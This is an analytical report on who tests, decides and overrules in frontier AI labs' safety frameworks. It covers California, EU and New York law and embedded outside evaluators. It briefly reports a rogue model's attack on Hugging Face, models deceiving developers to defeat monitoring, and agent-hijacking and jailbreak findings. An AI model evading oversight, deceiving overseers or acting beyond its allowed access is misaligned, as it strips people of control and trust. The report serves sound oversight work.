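In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants the industry to slow down together, though Anthropic has acted alone on the first step of his plan, which is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The stock market filing is consistent with this, and Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic will admit the evaluators but will not slow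 the frontier on its own.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings and councils

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for its early-warning evaluations that a model should reach before the related Critical Capability Level. The gap between the two, called the safety buffer, is meant to leave time between an alarming test result and a dangerous model.

In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind said that it might test more often or move its alert threshold if progress made the buffer between the alert and dangerous capability too small. Suppose a model would be dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, models gain five points a month, and safeguards take three months to build. The alert would have to come at 65 or lower. If progress doubled to ten points a month, an alert at 65 would leave only six weeks to build the safeguards.

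When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and analyses the risk, with help from internal and outside experts as needed. It then draws up a response plan, which usually consists of security measures and safeguards against misuse. Version 2.0 required appropriate governance bodies, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council, to approve the plan, but it did not specify which of them had to agree. The company said only that it might pause deployment or development if it could not find adequate safeguards.

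Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, kept early-warning evaluations at the core of the process and added broader assessments that end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The latest version, 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 17 April 2026), added a governance section. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the update an improvement overall but the governance section thin. It says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

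Google's annual responsibility report (2026) describes releases more concretely. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, while other reviews cover the many products that use them. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements these forums. That role does not necessarily give the council the power to overturn a launch review's decision.

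Committees have some advantages over Anthropic's arrangement, since their members can come from outside the team that built the model and a company-wide council may care less about any single launch. But when Google attributes decisions to forums and councils, outsiders cannot tell who would be accountable for a bad decision. Google DeepMind's account of its early-warning process likewise refers to the testers only as "we".

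### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The policies of these four companies differ a good deal in what they promise to do. METR compared them in December 2025.

| Does the policy include it? | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
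| When or how often to test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

METR found some form of internal or external accountability in all twelve policies it studied. The policies are much vaguer about who is responsible for acting when a threshold is reached.

Meta's rule on halting development at its critical threshold does not name the person who would give that order.

Microsoft rates a tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical, and the rating informs decisions about safeguards and deployment. The rule on ratings does not specify who assigns them or who makes those decisions. Microsoft uses descriptions of what a model can do rather than fixed scores because it considers the science of risk assessment too new for anything more rigid. The ratings therefore depend a good deal on who interprets the descriptions.

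Amazon is more specific about who applies safeguards when a model crosses a critical threshold. The team that developed the model does this. The rule covers the first line of defence but assigns nobody to check whether the safeguards are good enough.

xAI relies more than most companies on numerical benchmarks, which could make the identity of the decision-maker less important. If a policy set a maximum score and banned any release above it, an outsider could apply the rule as easily as an executive. But xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so it has not promised to follow them.

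### Zhipu AI and the lack of Chinese frameworks

None of the twelve policies on METR's list came from a company in mainland China. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer of large language models, promised a framework in 2024 but had not published it by December 2025, almost a year after the deadline.

Zhipu AI may have staff who test its models for dangerous capabilities, and China's government may require its own tests. But without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell who does that work, who decides what the results mean or whether anyone could stop a release. The same was true of Mistral AI in France.

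### Which differences matter

The table compares OpenAI with the other developers. It groups Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI because their threshold rules leave most of the same questions open, though other parts of their policies may answer some.

| Developer | Who tests? | Who writes the risk assessment? | Who challenges it? | Who decides? | Who can overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff, with research leaders for three subjects | Staff whom the framework does not specify | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
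| Anthropic | The Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science and Safeguards | Internal experts whom the policy does not name | Staff, and sometimes outside reviewers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the board and the Trust must also approve some reports |
| Google DeepMind | "We", with outside experts as needed | No author named in the early-warning process | Governance councils, under version 2.0 | The Launch Review forum, for model releases | Unclear; the AGI Futures Council includes Alphabet directors |
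| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | No team named in the threshold rules | No author named there | Some form of oversight in every policy, according to METR | No person named there | No body named there |
| Zhipu AI | No framework published by December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The independence of the testers matters most, because everyone else in the process depends on their evidence. OpenAI's testers are in an organisation whose head is responsible for both research and safety. At Anthropic, the officer who approves the risk assessment also helps oversee model development. Anthropic does more to offset these dual roles, since staff objections reach the board and the Trust has a say in choosing outside reviewers.

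When a developer names an officer, outsiders know whom to question and staff know whom to warn. Of these developers, only Anthropic has a policy that clearly requires approval from both such an officer and the chief executive.

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release, because it can halt any launch and an agreement with two state attorneys general protects that power. Anthropic's directors could also overrule Amodei, as boards generally can, but the company's policy requires their approval only when the argument about competitors plays a major role. However, Anthropic must send its directors every Risk Report along with the staff's criticisms, while OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves it to the committee to request reports. A board that had OpenAI's power and received the information Anthropic's directors get would be a better check than either company has now.

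## Checks from law, outside evaluators and public reporting

Until recently, outsiders who thought a company had broken its own safety framework could do little except complain in public, because the frameworks were voluntary. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and European regulators gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Outside evaluators have also started working in the companies' offices, though the companies still decide much of what the evaluators may see and publish.

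### What the laws require

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as the first US law to regulate frontier developers. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write a framework for catastrophic risk, publish it, follow it and review it every year. They choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but a company breaks the law if it fails to follow the ones it has published or makes materially misleading statements about its compliance.

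The EU's AI Act is the binding law in Europe, and companies can sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, and Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

| Rules | Dates | What a developer writes or publishes | What it reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
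| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | From 1 January 2026 | A public framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
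| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A public framework similar to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

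California's law also covers a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not receive these summaries. A developer must also report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, it must report the event only if the event meets another part of the law's definition of a reportable incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reporting duty might therefore not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody as far as the public knows.

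Legal protection for staff who report dangers is fairly strong but covers few people. California bars retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they have reasonable cause to report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The law covers a preparedness team well, but may not cover a product engineer who notices the same danger. It lists the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the authority to act as recipients of reports, but not outside evaluators or journalists. The EU Code asks companies not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities, while New York's law has no comparable section.

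California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older and broader laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

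Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents he alleges as one violation, though a court could count differently. An order to change how OpenAI monitors and isolates its models would matter much more than a penalty of that size. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he describes.

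He also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If he wins on that point, developers could be liable for safety promises that no AI law required them to make. That liability could make them more honest, but it could also lead them to promise less.

### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 in response to the Californian and European rules. It counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. (California's law also counts serious injuries towards the 50.) The older Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 300 people or caused $20 billion in property damage would therefore count as severe only under the newer framework.

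The lower bar has changed OpenAI's thresholds little in biology and cybersecurity, where the top two tiers in the legal document nearly repeat the definitions of High and Critical. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous whether the attack would kill 50 people or 5,000. That argument is weaker in cybersecurity, because a model that can't defeat hardened targets might still be enough for an attack that does $1 billion in damage to a large but poorly defended company.

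Adding harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk categories made more difference, since the Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for either. OpenAI also now documents, for each model, why the remaining risk is acceptable and when that reasoning might stop being valid. Every six months it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models often could use this exception repeatedly while customers kept using the older models.

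OpenAI assesses the framework at least once every 12 months. Its legal department helps set the terms of that review and determines which updates the document needs, though preparedness staff can propose changes. OpenAI must publish important changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The legal department's role makes sense for a document meant to meet legal requirements, but lawyers mainly consider whether the company complies, and a model can be dangerous in ways that no law yet covers.

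For internal use, the framework covers only cases in which a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI names this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California's law. Only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. Regulators would therefore probably find it harder to enforce this rule, the strictest OpenAI has written, than the milder ones in its legal document.

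A dispute from February 2026 shows how California's law could turn a disagreement about a developer's safety framework into a legal one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework requires for a High cyber rating, Fortune reported. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply to models that can also work autonomously for long periods. The framework ties the requirement to large-scale internal use, so the Midas Project's reading is closer to the text.

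### What testing before release allows

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessments can confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Evaluators usually get access to a model for a limited time before release, through the kind of programming interface business customers use. Some also get a version with fewer safeguards. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

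Evaluators tend to divide the work by subject. One developer told Future of Life Institute (2025) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its models' cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, along with an early version of the safeguards. METR measured how well the models worked on their own, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and deception.

For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails (METR, 2026). It also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account before publication.

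Such tests can still find serious problems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its staff first thought attackers couldn't use them. After more work, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If the evaluation had ended a few days earlier, CAISI might have reported that the flaws were harmless.

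In another case, AISI found a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI did not have time to test the final version properly. OpenAI said its own red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that this version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but the public had no independent confirmation. The agreements behind these government tests are voluntary, so AISI could not delay the release until it had finished testing.

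Even a well-run test of this kind mostly covers the model. It can't show whether OpenAI monitors the models it uses internally or whether the Safety Advisory Group saw all the important evidence. Evaluators have to work inside the company to check those things.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try this out between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected the safeguards it relies on, but the researchers have not verified this.

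OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. Some secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed account of a weakness could help someone exploit it. But the terms were too restrictive. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose those redactions on their own, so readers couldn't tell whether something important was missing. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations.

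Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit carried out the separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, with six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access alone would not have fixed this, because evaluators also need enough people and time to review the material they get.

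### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes the terms in detail.

| Assessor | Task | Stay | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after redaction of confidential material |
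| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, test results, safety case documents and approved researchers | No public results about models used only internally |
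| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models, to monitor and debug training | Not announced | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has better publication rights than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it must establish the fact independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

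Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This is a serious limit, because the employees with the most worrying information may be the least willing to let OpenAI know they are sharing it.

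OpenAI's recent firing of three safety researchers may make staff more cautious. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. AI companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. That is a good reason to limit what evaluators copy or publish, but a weaker reason to control whom they talk to, since a confidentiality agreement could also cover conversations.

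The November agreements do not provide employee-like access, but they could still produce useful work, and thezvi welcomes them as a first step. He finds it plausible that they meet OpenAI's commitments under a voluntary White House accord signed in September, but not that they meet Altman's separate promise. The biggest omission is that no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own framework or whether its biology and cybersecurity ratings are right. The programme mainly covers alignment and monitoring, so much of the preparedness function has no inside check.

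The assessors also differ in independence. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic made a similar commitment in September 2026 and has come closer to keeping it. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge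 redactions in public.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic can therefore keep SecureBio's findings private, even though they concern one of the company's most important capability judgements.

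Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The money could help with the shortage of evaluators, but Accenture also helps businesses use AI, so it has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with developers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which has monetary value. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own evaluators.

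METR had deeper access in an earlier project at Anthropic. Over about 11 weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, partly because of AI. METR's staff disagreed about some of this and described considerable uncertainty.

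Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom NDTV describes as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). (If NDTV is right, he has taken the role back from Jared Kaplan.) He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a good argument, because faster development at other companies would increase the risk METR is worried about. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement much as it used to trust Anthropic's.

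### What public reports let a reader check

Readers can learn from a system card which rating a model received, which tests the company ran, and sometimes whether the scores support the rating. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, gave enough detail for readers to judge how much the High rating proved.

Readers usually can't check whether the testers elicited the model's full capabilities, because the public can't use the version without refusals. They also can't see the tests a company left out. In a post on trustworthy evaluations, OpenAI proposes a good standard, which is that a report should specify the claim a test was meant to examine and the evidence that the result is valid. By that standard, OpenAI's first announcement that Astra might be Critical gave readers very little information, because it included no scores.

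METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most detailed outside reviews of whether a developer's conclusions hold up under its own policy. In its February 2026 review, METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR saw more information for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the August report, Anthropic put the speed-up just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.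 In public, Anthropic had written only that the figure was not yet two. That statement may have been true, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold. Brinsa is a consultant commenting on METR's work, so his account needs some caution, but METR's own conclusion supports this point.

These reviews cover one company that agreed to them. Nobody has published a comparable study of whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group follows its procedures, and Anthropic's yearly check covers only its own procedures.

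The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, could extend outside checks to more companies. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These arrangements would be new for developers that have published little about who checks their safety work. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. It adds no fines to those in the Californian and European laws.

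Much will depend on what counts as an audit. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November programme supports its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. If that is right, a company can make progress on those commitments while choosing its own assessors, approving the staff they speak to and excluding its capability ratings from their work.
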